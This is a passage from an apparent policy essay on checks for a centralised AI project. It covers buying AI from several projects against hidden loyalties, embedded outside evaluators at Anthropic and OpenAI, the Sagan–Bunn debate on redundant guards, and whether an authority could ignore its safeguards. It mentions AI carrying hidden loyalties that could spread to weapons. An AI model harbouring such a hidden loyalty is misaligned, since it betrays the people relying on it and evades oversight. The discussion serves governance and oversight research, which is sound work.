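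They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent projects, so that one project's hidden loyalty could not spread to every weapon. Armed forces could not do this if there were only one project. The danger would remain even with several weapons makers if they all used that project's AI to design and run their systems.

If a government centralises anyway, Davidson and colleagues would keep as much as possible outside the project. Several companies could sell services based on the project's models, the legislature could approve top appointments, and allied governments could share oversight. Who gets access would depend on what the AI can do. Defenders of critical computer systems would get powerful hacking tools first, and members of all major parties would get AI that gives strategic advice, so that the government could not keep it to itself.

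These precautions would slow research and create detailed records that could cause a developer legal trouble. Davidson and colleagues expect the precautions to help even against leaders who could remove them, because they think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is plausible, but nobody has measured what share of would-be usurpers would instead plan patiently and remove the precautions first.

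### Keep outside judges

Outside testers have often examined models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using the model internally. It says the attack on Hugging Face arose far too early in development for a final test to have caught it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can see how it trains and monitors its models.

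Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access like an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members, with desks and company equipment. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

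Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic chose and invited it. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, although doing so would attract attention.

Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they judge or depend on it financially. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other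 significant business with the developers they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord. But he says they fall short of Altman's promise because the assessors do not get employee-level access. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

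Even a well-informed evaluator may have no influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Neither company's announcement gives an evaluator the legal power to stop a model that Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have.

New audit laws in California and Illinois could make outside checks harder to remove, because a company that dislikes a finding cannot repeal a state law. Their value still depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what happens after a bad report. They would do little to restrain a national project, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. Congress could also override the state laws for private developers. Another national body or an allied government would therefore need the power to appoint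 a national authority's auditors.

### Can there be too many safeguards?

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can make a site less secure. The guards may share a fault, and any new guard could be working for the attackers. Guards may also make less effort when they expect others to do the job, and the people running a well-guarded site may take more risks.

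Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every extra guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's chance. Bunn found it more plausible that each newcomer reduces the others' effectiveness by a proportion, such as 15% or 5%. If any one guard can stop the attack and they act independently, the results are:

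| Number of guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On the first assumption, even a third guard does slight harm. On the last, extra guards soon stop helping but do no harm. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth. He added that larger forces can use a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with something that could cause a catastrophe. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found support for two of its three mechanisms: shared faults could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the problem worse.

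Every new auditor with access to an AI authority's model weights could steal them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Every new committee also gives the others a reason to assume that somebody else has read the test results. Founders could reduce both problems by giving each checker a separate question and only the access needed to answer it, so that an evaluator who studies how staff respond to warnings, for example, would not get a copy of the model.

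### What would stop the authority from ignoring its checks?

Forethought's researchers warned in 2024 that a government could reverse the policies meant to restrain a single project. A dissent channel, a monitoring team and an internal rule against misuse depend on the goodwill of the people they restrain. These safeguards help honest leaders avoid mistakes and make dishonest leaders act more openly, but they cannot force anyone to obey.

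A law is a stronger safeguard as long as courts and legislators can enforce it. The strongest safeguards give outsiders control of something the authority needs. If Japan holds part of a key, for example, it can withhold that part without having to persuade Washington. Similarly, a rival developer can inspect a suspicious model without relying on the expertise of the company that built it. But these outsiders have their own interests. A country could demand money for the use of its key, and a rival could exaggerate a danger to win customers.

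Independent power also shrinks if the authority no longer needs what others control. The Netherlands has influence over a project that needs Dutch chipmaking machines, but much less over one whose AI can design a replacement. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislators, auditors and allied governments to have capable AI themselves. Wider access raises the risk of theft and misuse, and reducing that risk was one of the reasons for centralising. Founders who want to keep the authority's promises enforceable will have to accept some of that risk and grant access while the authority still depends on the people who receive it.
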